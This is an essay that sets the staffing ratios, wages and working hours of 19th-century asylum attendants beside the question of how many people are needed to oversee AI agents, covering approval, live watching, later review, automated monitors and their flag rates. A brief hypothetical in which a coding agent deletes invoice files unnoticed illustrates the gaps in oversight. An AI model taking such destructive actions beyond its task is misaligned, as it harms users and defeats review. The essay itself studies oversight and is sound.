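# Asylum staffing ratios since 1854 and the number of people needed to oversee AI

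## What did asylum attendants do, and what do people who oversee AI do?

A staffing ratio sets how many people one worker looks after, or how much work one worker checks. In the 1850s, the physicians who ran American mental hospitals, then called asylums, wrote down a ratio for their attendants. These workers lived on or near the wards and cared for and watched patients all day. Today, lawmakers and many of the companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems want people to supervise what these systems do. The companies now face a staffing question too, because somebody has to decide how many people that takes.

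### Kirkbride and moral treatment

Thomas Story Kirkbride (1809–1883) was a physician from a Pennsylvania Quaker family. He earned his medical degree in 1832, trained at a Quaker asylum, and in 1840 became the first superintendent of the Pennsylvania Hospital for the Insane in Philadelphia, a post he held until his death. A superintendent was both chief physician and general manager. Kirkbride's 1854 book on how to build and run such hospitals became the standard guide, and the National Library of Medicine's *State Hospital for the Insane for 200 Patients, 1854* credits him with the major influence on American mental hospitals in the 19th century. Some "Kirkbride hospitals" were still in use in the mid-20th century. In the 1880 edition, online as Kirkbride Buildings' *The Construction of Hospitals for the Insane*, he wrote that he had lived among patients for forty-two years and had been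 personally responsible for more than eight thousand of them.

In 1844 Kirkbride helped to found the Association of Medical Superintendents of American Institutions for the Insane, the forerunner of the American Psychiatric Association. The superintendents met every year, inspected hospitals and issued professional advice. According to Kirkbride's chapter on the association, which Kirkbride Buildings also reproduces, its members included the heads of nearly every respectable hospital for the insane on the continent. They adopted twenty-six propositions on construction in 1851 and fourteen on organization in 1853. The 1853 propositions, published as *On The Organization Of Hospitals for the Insane*, set a minimum of one attendant for every ten patients.

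The superintendents wanted that many attendants because they practised moral treatment, in which "moral" meant roughly what "psychological" means now. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Of Beneficent Buildings and Bedside Manners* traces the method to Philippe Pinel, a French physician who experimented with freeing patients from shackles, and William Tuke, an English Quaker who believed that people treated as friends would begin to act like friends. Games, lectures, parties and exercise filled the patients' day. The historian Nancy Tomes summarizes Pinel and Tuke as believing that staff who did all this diligently would need no restraint or harsh treatment. Kirkbride never went quite that far and kept some restraint in reserve.

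Moral treatment depended on the conduct of whoever was with the patient, usually an attendant. The 1866 *Rules, Regulations and By-Laws* of the New York State Lunatic Asylum at Utica required staff to administer the "law of kindness" and stated that nobody who worked only for wages deserved a place. Attendants were to address patients as Mr., Mrs. or Miss and never return a blow or an insult. If a patient was highly excited, they were to call for help before entering the room, to avoid a struggle.

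### An attendant's day

The state hospital at Harrisburg set out its attendants' duties in a rulebook it printed in 1851, the *Rules and Regulations of the Penn'a State Lunatic Hospital*. The bell rang at five, and attendants got the patients washed, combed and dressed before breakfast at half past six. They fetched medicine from the office at six, noon and seven in the evening, and made sure that each patient took the whole dose. They aired and made the beds, swept the halls and had the ward ready for inspection by ten. At meals they carved, served, saw that everyone ate properly, and counted the knives and forks afterwards. They also shaved the patients.

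In the hours between, attendants at Utica talked with patients, read to them and kept them tidy and warm. They could stay in their own rooms only long enough to adjust their clothing. On walks they kept the group together and away from railroads, canals, wells and woods. At Harrisburg, attendants ended the day by checking that each patient was in the right room, saying good night, locking the door and checking the bolt a second time. The hospital closed at half past nine, sixteen and a half hours after the morning bell.

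Every part of the job involved watching patients. The Harrisburg rules list the times when a suicidal patient was most likely to act: on rising, just after going to bed, at dusk, at meals, or whenever the attendant seemed distracted. According to the rules, "a moment's neglect may lead to as serious consequences as a whole hour." If a patient escaped through an attendant's carelessness, the hospital charged the attendant the cost of bringing the patient back. Rulebooks are much better evidence of what managers wanted than of what attendants did.

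### What overseeing AI involves

Human oversight of AI means people approving, watching or checking what an AI system does, with the power to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate, which means an organization must assign the role to particular people and train them for it.

AI agents are the systems that make the staffing question hard. They carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Software developers started using them early. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

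Suppose a company's invoices round the sales tax wrongly, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the fault. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes the process that follows as a loop. An AI model proposes an action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software around the model carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action, until the task is finished or someone stops the loop. A session is one such run on one task, with its record of actions.

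A person can oversee that session in three ways:

- **Approval before an action.** The program halts and displays the command it is about to run, perhaps one that deletes old invoice files. The developer allows it or refuses.
- **Watching while it happens.** The developer lets the session run, follows the steps on the screen, and interrupts when the edits stray into the wrong part of the code.
- **Checking afterwards.** A colleague reads the changed code, or the record of the session, once the run is over. The same form exists well outside software. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read through students' past conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers.

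Here, a reviewer is anyone who does any of this work. What the reviewer looks at matters as much as when. Wu and colleagues distinguish the code an agent produces from the actions it takes while producing it, because a command can delete data, or opening a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. A colleague who reads only the corrected tax calculation would not learn that the invoice files had been deleted.

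A company with thousands of sessions a day will not have people read them all. It can use an automated monitor, which is software, often itself an AI model, that screens sessions and passes some to human reviewers. The flag rate is the share of sessions the monitor passes on, and a false alarm is a flagged session in which nothing was wrong.

Specialists often describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to the "loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. It also correctly says that a person can't approve every action an agent takes on a long task, but coding agents do stop for permission before some actions, and developers answer those requests throughout the day.

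There is also a dispute over whether approval counts as oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reserves the term for people outside the normal chain of decisions who can step in without being part of each one. On that view, an approver is part of the process, and one who approves everything provides no meaningful oversight. The dispute matters less for a count of staff, since approving takes the same number of hours whatever it is called.

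Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, companies must design systems in the Act's high-risk category so that the people assigned to oversee them can monitor their operation, interpret their output, override it and stop the system safely, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This duty does not apply until 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The article specifies a number of people only for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces. At least two competent people must confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

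A reviewer needs more than the legal power to stop a system, and meeting the other requirements takes time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concluded that a person overseeing an agent must know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a small error spreads.

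### Why "one to N" can mislead

People tend to describe supervision by the number of patients or machines per supervisor, a figure that is easy to remember but also to misread.

Kirkbride planned for hospitals of 250 patients. At the association's minimum, a hospital that size would employ 25 attendants, a payroll ratio (patients divided by all attendants employed) of ten to one. Kirkbride divided the patients among sixteen wards, a little over fifteen to each, according to the chapter on wards at Kirkbride Buildings. Twenty-five attendants are too few to put two on every ward, so if nine wards have two, the other seven have one. Even on a ward with two, one was often away fetching medicine or taking patients walking, so the Harrisburg and Utica rules required at least one attendant to be present on each ward at all times. When each ward had only one attendant present, the on-duty ratio (patients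 divided by attendants present on the wards at a given hour) was close to sixteen to one, compared with the payroll ratio of ten to one.

Even fewer staff were on duty at night. Harrisburg had one watchman for the men's side and one watchwoman for the women's, each making a full round at least every hour. In a hospital of 250 patients, that would be one person awake for every 125 patients. The danger was somewhat less than this ratio suggests, because the attendants slept in the building and the watch could wake them.

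Staff leave widens the gap between the two ratios. At the London Asylum in Ontario, according to Western Libraries' *Attendants and Working Conditions*, attendants generally had every second Sunday off and one further day every six weeks. With four days off in every 42, the asylum had to employ about 21 attendants to have 19 present on an average day. The relief factor, people employed divided by people on duty, was therefore about 1.1, not counting sickness and evenings out. It was this low because attendants lived in and worked nearly all their waking hours. By comparison, a post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so it needs more than four employees working 40 hours each.

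The ratio also depends on who is counted. Harrisburg had supervisors and teachers who spent much of their time among the patients, but the association's minimum covered only people "in immediate attendance". A hospital that included its teachers could report a better ratio without adding anyone to the wards at night.

A second difficulty is that the number of people or machines under supervision may be a poor measure of the work they create. Kirkbride thought a ward could hold as many as twenty quiet patients with no more trouble than fewer than ten whose condition was less settled. The workload varies far more with AI agents. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* relays the account of one developer whose code changes grew from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived, which left tens of times as much to read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026)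 point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent also produces a long trail of intermediate steps, faster than anyone can properly review them.

The number of agents a reviewer supervises can be a poor guide to the number of events they must review, as an invented example shows. One reviewer supervises a single agent that stops for approval 200 times a day. Another supervises a thousand agents that run 5,000 sessions a day, but an automated monitor flags only one session in 500, so the reviewer sees ten. The second reviewer has a thousand times as many agents but a twentieth as many events to review, though each event may take much longer, and the low number is reassuring only if the monitor misses little. A company has to staff for the review load, which is the hours of human review that a given volume of AI activity creates.

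Even a careful count of reviews misses some of the hours people spend overseeing AI. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began overseeing the agent while they were still configuring it and planning the task. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and divided their supervision into seven stages. Review was one, and the others included planning, waiting, and repairing the agent's work by hand.

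A hospital in 1854 and a company running AI agents today both have to ask how many overseers the work needs and what keeps that number from shrinking once somebody has to pay for them. For the hospitals, at least, the first question has a written answer, which includes the monthly wage.

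## How many staff did Kirkbride prescribe in 1854, and at what pay?

In the early 1850s, Kirkbride drafted the propositions in which the superintendents' association set a minimum of one attendant for every ten patients. Then in 1854 he published his own book, which gave a rule for staffing each ward, a staff list for the whole hospital and rates of pay. For 250 patients, his ward rule required at least 32 attendants, seven more than the association's minimum.

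### What the association required

The propositions on construction came first, at a meeting in Philadelphia in May 1851. *On the Construction of Hospitals for the Insane*, as an English journal printed it in 1854, gives 250 as the maximum number of patients for one building and 200 as a better maximum. (The association loosened this limit in 1866.) A hospital for 200 or more needed at least eight wards for each sex, sixteen in all, so that staff could separate patients with different conditions.

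Each ward was nearly self-contained, with a parlor, a dining room, a bath room, a clothes room, single bedrooms and a shared dormitory. A dumb waiter (a small hand-worked lift) and a speaking tube connected it to the kitchen or another central part of the building, which would have saved attendants many trips off the ward. The dormitory opened into a bedroom for two attendants, so somebody slept within reach of the patients.

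Sixteen of those bedrooms hold 32 people, so the association had in effect asked architects to make room for 32 attendants two years before it voted on how many a hospital must employ.

That vote took place in Baltimore in May 1853. *Propositions and Resolutions* (1876), a pamphlet collecting the official opinions of the Association of Medical Superintendents of American Institutions for the Insane, dates the organization propositions to that meeting. So does the *History of the Association of Medical Superintendents*, which covers 1844 to 1874. Later resolutions of the association mention propositions of 1852 and 1856, but these dates appear to be mistakes. The *History* lists the twenty physicians who attended the 1853 meeting, including John Curwen of Harrisburg, whose hospital had printed its attendants' rulebook two years earlier.

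The eleventh of the fourteen propositions sets the one-to-ten minimum for attendants and adds that "a much larger proportion" would usually be better, but the members never wrote down how much larger.

The neighboring propositions in *On The Organization Of Hospitals for the Insane* list other staff besides the attendants, all of whom the members called "absolutely necessary". Each sex needed a supervisor, who watched over attendants and patients and carried messages between them and the officers. Each supervisor would have overseen 12 or 13 attendants in a hospital with 25, and 16 in a hospital with 32. Hospitals with more than 200 patients also needed a second assistant physician and an apothecary, who could take on other duties in the men's wards. The members said every hospital needed an "efficient night-watch" because of the risk of fire and accidents.

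The members named no sum for pay in their proposition. They wrote that everyone who cared for patients should be active, vigilant, cheerful, healthy, kind, educated and trustworthy, and that hospitals should pay enough to get such people.

The association could advise hospitals but could not make them comply. Inside each hospital, the superintendent hired and dismissed everyone who cared for patients, and a board of trustees inspected the building at least twice a month. In 1875 the association's members resolved that extra officials who judged attendants' conduct would do more harm than good.

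### Two attendants to a ward

Kirkbride's *On the construction, organization, and general arrangements of hospitals for the insane* (1854) turned these general standards into a plan for a 250-patient hospital. His central staffing rule was that at least two attendants should be working on each ward at all times. Two attendants on each of sixteen wards comes to 32 attendants, or one for every 7.8 patients. In a hospital of 200 patients, the size the association preferred, the same 32 attendants would be one for every 6.25 patients.

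Under the association's minimum, seven wards had only one attendant each. The rule would have added a second, so that one could take patients out walking while the other stayed with the rest.

If Kirkbride meant "at any given time" literally, a hospital needed more than 32 people on the payroll, because attendants had days off. If it gave as much leave as the London Asylum in Ontario, it would have had to employ 35 or 36 to keep 32 at work on an average day, before allowing for sickness. That would lower the payroll ratio to about seven to one.

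Kirkbride adjusted for differences between patients mainly by varying the number in each ward. Two attendants would have ten patients each in a ward of twenty quiet patients, but four each in a ward of eight highly excited ones. In the 1880 edition of his book, which Kirkbride Buildings reproduces, he explained that group size mattered because one excitable patient could change the whole character of a quiet ward within an hour. Small wards also made it easier to avoid seclusion, or shutting a patient alone in a room, because even a violent patient could spend time outside the room if the corridor wasn't crowded with others in the same state.

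The full staff was 71, about 36 women and 35 men, all living in or near the hospital. If 32 were attendants, they made up 45% of the total. The other 39 were the physicians, the steward (who did the buying and kept the accounts), the matron, supervisors, teachers, the night watch and workers in many other trades, including cooks, bakers, seamstresses, gardeners, laundry workers and dairymaids.

Seventy-one employees for 250 patients is one for every 3.5 patients. More than half of those employees would have had jobs other than attending to patients on a ward, so the ratio is less generous than it seems when compared with one to ten. The figure also leaves out work done by patients, since Kirkbride expected those who were well enough to help on the grounds and in their own wards.

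### What the posts paid

Kirkbride's book did what the association had not done and put a price on liberal pay. These are his yearly rates in 1854 dollars:

| Post | Pay a year |
|---|---|
| Physician-in-chief (superintendent) | $1,500–2,500 |
| Steward | $500 |
| Assistant physician | $300–500, with board |
| Supervisor | $175–250 |
| Engineer | $240 |
| Carpenter | $240 |
| Teacher | $175–200 |
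| Farmer or gardener | $144–200 |
| Carriage driver | $168 |
| Attendant | $108–168 |
| Cook or baker | $100–150 |
| Night watch | $108 |
| Seamstress | $96 |

An attendant earned $9 to $14 a month, or roughly $3,900 to $6,000 a year in 2025 prices. Attendants also had free lodging, since they slept in the rooms beside the dormitories, and almost certainly had free meals.

Kirkbride proposed paying the superintendent $1,500 a year if his family lived in the hospital and $2,500 if they lived in a private house. This suggests that housing and supporting a senior physician's household was worth about $1,000 a year. An attendant's bed and meals were worth much less, but perhaps still a good deal compared with a wage of $108.

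Kirkbride argued for good pay because the work was "peculiarly trying to the mental and physical powers of any individual" and because low pay made it hard to recruit. A few hospitals paid well, he wrote, but many paid far too little to attract and keep the best people. He also wrote that attendants' duties were often "harassing", especially on wards with excited patients, so managers should give attendants a reasonable amount of relaxation and make their position as comfortable as they could.

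His own table does not support this argument well. A hospital had to compete with other employers for its carpenters and drivers, so the table lets us compare attendants' pay with pay in ordinary trades. A gardener earned more than an attendant at both ends of the pay range. The best-paid attendant earned the same as the carriage driver, and the carpenter earned at least $72 more than any attendant. Attendants earned more than seamstresses and slightly more than cooks. The association wanted attendants to be educated and unusually patient, but Kirkbride proposed to pay them about what a hospital paid for ordinary manual work. He may have been right that many hospitals paid even less, in which case his rates were liberal only by the standards of asylums.

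An attendant promoted to supervisor started at $175, just above the top attendant's wage, and could reach $250. But there were only two supervisors for 32 attendants, so very few attendants could count on promotion.

### What the attendants cost

Multiplying these wages by the two staffing levels shows how much money lay between the minimum and Kirkbride's rule in a hospital of 250 patients:

| | Association's minimum | Two to a ward |
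|---|---|---|
| Attendants | 25 | 32 |
| Patients per attendant | 10 | 7.8 |
| Attendants' wages a year | $2,700–4,200 | $3,456–5,376 |
| Wages per patient a year | $10.80–16.80 | $13.82–21.50 |

The seven extra attendants cost between $756 and $1,176 a year in wages, or about $3 to $5 for each patient. Even the higher sum is less than the superintendent's lowest salary. The full cost was somewhat higher because it included the attendants' food, which is not in the wage table.

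Good pay cost more than extra staff. Raising all 32 attendants from the bottom of Kirkbride's pay range to the top would have taken another $1,920 a year. A superintendent with a fixed budget had to choose between higher pay and more attendants, though Kirkbride wanted both. For $4,200, a hospital could employ 25 attendants at the top rate of $168, or 32 at about $131. Anyone who judged the hospital by its staffing ratio alone would prefer the second arrangement, but its attendants might be harder to recruit and quicker to leave.

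The night watch was the cheapest part of the plan. A watchman earned $108, the same as the lowest-paid attendant, and at Harrisburg he was the only person awake on one side of the building. Neglect was harder to notice in this job than in any other because nobody else was awake to see it.

Some asylums later used a machine to check that attendants made their patrols. The Science Museum Group's *time register for recording asylum warder patrols* describes a "pegging clock" from the Sussex asylum at Haywards Heath in England, dated 1870–1920. It looked like a grandfather clock without hands and had pegs around a rotating dial. The attendant on patrol had to push in each peg at the right time. This showed that the attendant was awake, in the right place and safe from attack, but not whether they had looked at the patients on the way.

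### What the ratio rested on

Neither set of propositions cites any evidence, such as counts of injuries, escapes or recoveries. The eleventh proposition on organization limits each attendant to ten patients but does not explain why the limit is ten rather than eight or fifteen.

The superintendents reached their standards through committees, papers and discussion. According to the *History of the Association of Medical Superintendents*, in 1846 they asked Amariah Brigham of Utica to report on how many patients one institution should hold, and George Chandler of Worcester, Massachusetts, on whether night attendants were useful. In 1849 they made Kirkbride their standing committee on construction. He then wrote both sets of propositions, which his colleagues discussed and accepted. The association's standards are therefore largely one man's views, and their agreement with his book is not independent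 support for either.

Those colleagues knew the work well. The twenty at Baltimore came from as far apart as New Hampshire and Missouri, and nearly all of them worked in asylums. Kirkbride had run his hospital for about thirteen years. The preface to the 1876 pamphlet of the Association of Medical Superintendents of American Institutions for the Insane cites "very varied, extensive, and long-continued practical observation" and near-unanimous votes as the basis for the propositions. Kirkbride sat on the committee of three that compiled the pamphlet.

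Experience of this kind is evidence that care suffers on a ward with too few attendants, but it is much weaker evidence for a particular number. To find the ratio at which care began to suffer, the members would have had to compare outcomes in hospitals or wards with similar patients but different ratios. Neither the propositions nor the preface offers such a comparison. The association reaffirmed its standards in 1871 and 1874, and in 1880 Kirkbride called them "abundantly tested", but he seems to have meant that hospitals had used them for a long time and that he was satisfied with the results.

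The members also had an interest in the number of attendants required. More attendants would have made their own hospitals easier to run, which might have pushed the number up. But people who vote on a minimum for their own institutions have some reason to choose one that most of them can already meet. This could explain why the association planned bedrooms for 32 attendants but required only 25, though this is a guess at their motives.

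In the 1880 edition at Kirkbride Buildings, Kirkbride justified his limit of 250 patients by saying that a hospital should take no more than its chief physician could visit every day, or almost every day. He thought 200 was a better maximum if many patients had recently fallen ill and needed more of the physician's attention, and the number could rise a little if more of them were chronic cases. A hospital also needed enough patients to provide company for each class and to make varied occupations and amusements affordable. At one minute each, 250 visits take a little over four hours. This rough calculation depends on how much time one person has and how much attention each patient needs, and readers can dispute either figure.

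The propositions contain nothing similar for the attendants, but Kirkbride's ward sizes suggest a possible origin for the minimum of one attendant to ten patients. The largest ward he thought workable held twenty quiet patients, who would have had two attendants at that ratio. If the members had such a ward in mind, their minimum was set for the easiest ward in the hospital, and every other ward needed more attendants per patient.

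## Were the ratios and wages kept, and what followed where they were not?

Some hospitals kept to the superintendents' minimum of one attendant for every ten patients, and others fell well short of it. New York's public hospitals probably met it in 1894. The provincial asylum in Toronto averaged only one attendant for every sixteen patients between 1875 and 1905. Sunnyside, a New Zealand hospital, employed enough attendants to meet the minimum in 1913 but had too few on the wards. Where attendants were scarce, care became hurried and patients spent most of the night with nobody near them. Restraint and violence are harder to attribute to staff numbers, because low pay, overcrowding and physicians' habits often accompanied a shortage.

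### Ratios, pay and hours after 1854

In 1870 California sent a physician, E. T. Wilkins, to study how other places ran their asylums, and he visited 149 in America and Europe. In his report to the governor, *Insanity and Insane Asylums* (1871), he wrote that the best authorities wanted at least one attendant for every ten patients, and that some patients needed more. He also recommended generous wages, regular leave and rewards for long service, because he believed nothing harmed an asylum more than "inefficient and constantly changing attendants". Some asylums already raised attendants' pay each year for a set period, and a few in Europe paid an annuity after fifteen years.

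California's asylum at Stockton was a poor place to try this because it held 1,090 patients in a building meant for 720. Even a full staff would have worked in wards about 50% over capacity.

Attendants' working lives are much better documented in Toronto. James Moran's *Keepers of the Insane* draws on the asylum's pay lists, its letters and the diary of Daniel Clark, its superintendent from 1875 to 1905. When Clark took over, the asylum had about 650 patients. At the average of one attendant to sixteen patients, it would have had about 40 attendants, while the association's minimum was 65. If that average counts everyone on the payroll, even fewer were on the wards at any hour. The ratio also varied from ward to ward. Samuel Black looked after 28 quiet patients alone and also stood in for the porter. Clark told the government that this was "altogether too many for one man".

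Male attendants at Toronto earned $16 to $22 a month in 1876, and women earned $6 to $10 for nearly identical work, both with free board. The men earned about as much as a farm hand in the same county, who made about $17 a month with board in 1882, and they worked 15 or 16 hours a day. In an 1881 petition, they described their position as "genteel poverty". Women attendants earned about as much as the county's domestic servants or somewhat more, since a servant made about $6.50 a month with board in 1882. By 1889 the women's pay had risen to between $12.50 and $14.50 a month, compared with $7.33 for a servant.

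Kirkbride had warned that low pay would make good attendants hard to find. Clark had this trouble, and complained that he was losing his best men to the police, the nearby prison and the wholesale houses, which wanted night watchmen. A watchman in 1884 earned about $8.30 for a 70-hour week. An attendant worked about 90 hours for roughly half as much in cash, although his board made up some of the difference.

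Not everyone left, however. Moran traced all 116 attendants who worked at Toronto between 1876 and 1882:

| Length of service | Share of attendants |
|---|---|
| One year or less | 29% |
| Two to four years | 38% |
| Five to seven years | 20% |
| Eight years or more | 13% |

Eleven of them left and later came back. The true lengths of service were probably somewhat longer, because some pay lists are missing and women who married disappear from the record under new names. Counting everyone who passed through also makes the staff look less experienced than it was on an ordinary day, because someone who stayed for seven years is counted once, despite filling a post for as long as seven people who each stayed for one. Patients at Toronto saw many attendants come and go, but they probably also knew several who had been there for years.

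New York's figures look much better. Inmates of Willard's *1896 New York State Commission in Lunacy* gives 18,269 patients in the state's public hospitals on October 1, 1894, and 3,304 "medical and ordinary attendants". That is one for every 5.5 patients, but the phrase seems to include medical staff and perhaps others who did not work on the wards. The minimum required 1,827 attendants, so New York met it if at least 55% of the 3,304 were ward attendants.

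New York had recently set out to improve its staffing. The legislature had created the State Commission in Lunacy in 1889 to supervise the hospitals. In *The Practical Workings of the New Laws for the State Care* (1894), the commission's president, Carlos MacDonald, listed a higher ratio of attendants to patients, better pay and a proper night service among its achievements. He was describing his own commission's work, but the 1894 count fits what he wrote.

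Tennessee had trouble finding attendants during the First World War. *You Get What You Pay For*, a page on the asylum history website Canton Asylum for Insane Indians, quotes the superintendent of the state's Central Hospital in 1918. He wrote that between forty and sixty patients soiled their beds each night and that many needed changing again during the day. The state offered attendants $20 to $35 a month for this work. After adjusting for inflation, that was only about a third to a half more than Kirkbride's rates of 1854.

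The main figures are below. Toronto's pay is in Canadian dollars, and the ratios are for people employed unless the table says otherwise.

| Date | Hospital | Patients per attendant | Monthly pay | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1854 | Kirkbride's plan for 250 patients | 7.8 | $9–14 | — |
| 1876 | Toronto asylum | about 16 | men $16–22, women $6–10 | 15–16 |
| 1889 | Toronto asylum | about 16 | men $18–25, women $12.50–14.50 | 15–16 |
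| 1894 | New York public hospitals | 5.5, counting medical staff | — | — |
| 1913 | Sunnyside, men's side | 8.2 employed, 12.3 on duty by day | — | 12.5 |
| 1918 | Central Hospital, Tennessee | — | $20–35 | about 14, typical of asylums |

These hospitals differed in too many ways for the table to show a trend, let alone a steady decline from 1854. Hours did get shorter, at least at Sunnyside, and this greatly affected the number of attendants on the wards.

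### How one to eight became one to twelve at Sunnyside

An official inquiry in 1913 recorded that Sunnyside Mental Hospital employed 45 attendants, including the head attendant, for its 370 male patients. Two attendants were always on night duty for the whole men's side, and at the time two more spent the night with a single patient. That left 40 for the day, apart from the head attendant, and a quarter of those 40 were always on leave.

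| Who is counted | Attendants | Patients per attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone employed | 45 | 8.2 |
| Day staff, without the head attendant | 40 | 9.3 |
| Day staff not on leave | 30 | 12.3 |

The relief factor was therefore 45 divided by 30, or 1.5. Sickness left the remaining attendants with even more patients each. If three attendants were ill, each of the others would have had almost fourteen.

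Most of the gap came from leave. Attendants had 92 days off a year, a quarter of the total. On the other 273 days they alternated between shifts of thirteen and a half and eleven and a half hours, including three half-hour meal breaks. The job was still hard, but much easier than at the London Asylum in Ontario, where attendants had far less leave and the relief factor was only about 1.1. Shorter hours were good for attendants and quite possibly for their patience with the people in their care. But they also meant that a hospital needed more employees to keep the same number on the wards. If it didn't hire them, its payroll ratio would stay the same while fewer attendants were on duty.

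Witnesses told the inquiry that there should be one attendant for every eight or ten patients, which could mean attendants employed or attendants present. Sunnyside already had that many on its payroll. If the witnesses meant attendants present, as the inquiry assumed, the hospital was well short. To have 37 attendants on the wards by day, or one to ten, it would have needed a day staff of 50. With the head attendant and the four on nights, the total would have been 55, ten more than it had. For one to eight, the total would have been 68, half as many again as it had.

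At night, the two attendants on general duty had 185 patients each, whereas Kirkbride's hospital would have had 125 per attendant if it had kept the Harrisburg watch. One of the two attendants stayed in the infirmary ward, where patients with epilepsy slept. The other walked round the building once an hour, which took 45 minutes. A man who fell ill or tried to hang himself just after the patrol passed might have waited most of an hour for help. The inquiry wanted an attendant on every floor.

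The inquiry inferred from the staff's numbers and hours that it was too small and overworked to give patients the attention they were entitled to. It also found that attendants mostly followed the rules faithfully, and pointed to problems that more attendants would not have solved. Officials had known for nine years that the hospital lacked a reception ward and a hospital ward. Two physicians served about 700 men and women, and one of the physicians also had to run a 350-acre farm.

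### Rushed care at Toronto

Recovery rates depended too much on who the patients were to allow a fair comparison of well-staffed and badly staffed hospitals. Stockton was overcrowded, yet Wilkins counted nearly 48% of everyone admitted there since 1851 as cured, while recoveries in the American asylums he tabulated for 1870 came to about 33% of admissions. California sent patients to the asylum soon after they fell ill, when they were most likely to recover, and Wilkins expected a less crowded building to cure even more.

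In 1878 Clark asked his ward supervisors at Toronto how many patients they washed in one bathful of water. They told him two to four if the patients were very dirty, but some wards usually bathed ten to nineteen. Moran concludes that attendants did this to save time, since they had to wash the patients, make the beds and clean the rooms by nine in the morning.

This is believable, because between half past five and nine an attendant with sixteen patients had about thirteen minutes for each, including breakfast, while one with ten would have had twenty-one. But attendants also hated bathing patients, and Clark said it was often the most unpleasant part of their work, so some might have bathed them badly even with ten patients. Clark made a rule that no more than four people should share the water and that nobody should have a cold bath. He had evidently found cold baths as well. Moran suspects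 attendants sometimes used them to assert their authority, which a shortage of staff would not explain.

Escapes and suicide attempts at Toronto often had little to do with the number of attendants. In May 1878 a patient walking to the asylum farm in a group with two attendants ran off along a railroad track. He reached Owen Sound, the asylum spent $16.40 to bring him back, and Clark charged each attendant a dollar. Two years later, a man badly cut his throat with a carving knife that somebody had left out. Keeping the knife in a locked drawer would have prevented this and cost less than hiring another attendant.

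In another case, in August 1881, a woman tried to hang herself from a window shutter with her sheet. Luckily, the night nurse, Ellen Chandler, came in time to save her by throwing her weight on the sheet and tearing it. Nobody knows how many people at other hospitals died between rounds of the night watch, but the danger plainly increased with the time between rounds.

### Restraint and seclusion

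Supporters of moral treatment claimed that close attention could replace most restraint. If they were right, staff at a hospital with too few attendants would be tempted to use straps and locked rooms instead.

The best American figures come from an 1882 survey by two physicians, H. M. Bannister and H. N. Moyer. Twenty hospitals reported how much restraint and seclusion they had used in one month. Daniel Hack Tuke reprinted the results with the physicians' comments in *The Insane in the United States and Canada* (1885). On an average day, staff held about 1.5% of patients in some form of mechanical restraint, with hospitals ranging from none to more than 6%. Seclusion ranged up to nearly 3%. The share of patients given sleeping draughts every night ranged from none to more than 11%.

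A few patients spent much longer in restraint than the averages suggest. The hospitals that reported men and women separately restrained 172 patients for a total of almost 26,000 hours in one month, or about five hours a day each. They restrained fifteen of these patients constantly.

Bannister and Moyer also compared their results with English inspectors' records. English public asylums with about 40,000 patients had reported 3,240 instances of seclusion in a little over a year. Nineteen of the American hospitals, with fewer than 11,000 patients, reported 1,977 in one month. Per patient per month, seclusion was about 28 times as common in the American hospitals.

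Some details fit the idea that restraint replaced staff. One hospital's only restraint was the crib-bed, a covered bed that kept a patient in at night, and another used restraint mostly at night. A covered bed did part of a night attendant's job at no cost in wages. But the survey did not report how many attendants each hospital had, so it cannot show whether the hospitals with the fewest attendants restrained the most people.

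Bannister and Moyer's notes suggest other causes. The hospital with the crib-beds was overcrowded and had no proper wards for its most disturbed women, and another hospital had the same problem. At a third, a physician had ordered the only case of restraint that month, and the superintendent thought it was a mistake. English physicians had also been campaigning against restraint for decades, so physicians' beliefs probably accounted for some of the difference between the countries.

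Later events make doctrine look like a fairly strong explanation. According to a letter that Tuke quotes, twelve American asylums had practically abolished mechanical restraint by 1885. They did so within a few years, and policy can change much faster than an asylum can add a large number of staff. In New York, MacDonald wrote in 1894 that restraint had disappeared except in one or two hospitals that kept using old methods, but his commission had also increased the number of attendants and set up night service over the same period. I would guess that physicians had to want to give up restraint and then needed enough attendants to manage without it, but these sources cannot show how much each contributed.

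### Patients who did the hospital's work

Tuke visited Toronto in 1884 and found that about 60% of the patients who paid no fees were working. Patients sewed, did laundry, worked on the farm and helped bake bread. The tailors, bakers, laundresses and farmers they worked with also had to watch them, and Moran calls these employees "occasional attendants".

This makes the ratio of one to sixteen harder to interpret. With many patients out at work, an attendant might have had far fewer than sixteen to look after in the middle of the day. But the tradesmen they worked with had their own jobs to do. In 1882 the asylum's mason let a patient he had worked with for years stray off. The man turned up ten days later in a jail at Whitby, and Clark made the mason pay the $6.86 it cost to fetch him. Patients sometimes helped with supervision too. When a woman in the laundry seized an employee by the hair,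 another patient rescued the employee.

Kirkbride had thought that occupation was good for people, and many patients may well have preferred the farm to a day on the ward. But patients' work also saved on staff, so a hospital had reason to approve of it whether or not it helped the patient. At Toronto, the government's inspector wanted more patients in the tailor's shop so that it could make the attendants' uniforms cheaply, while Clark thought the job was too big for the shop. Duncan McArthur, a patient who worked there, asked for payment.

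The New York State Legislature's *Report of the Investigation of the State Commission in Lunacy* (1895) found that hospitals including Willard and Middletown had built houses for their superintendents partly with patients' labor. It is hard to see this work as either treatment or a response to a shortage of attendants.

### Violence, and how it came to light

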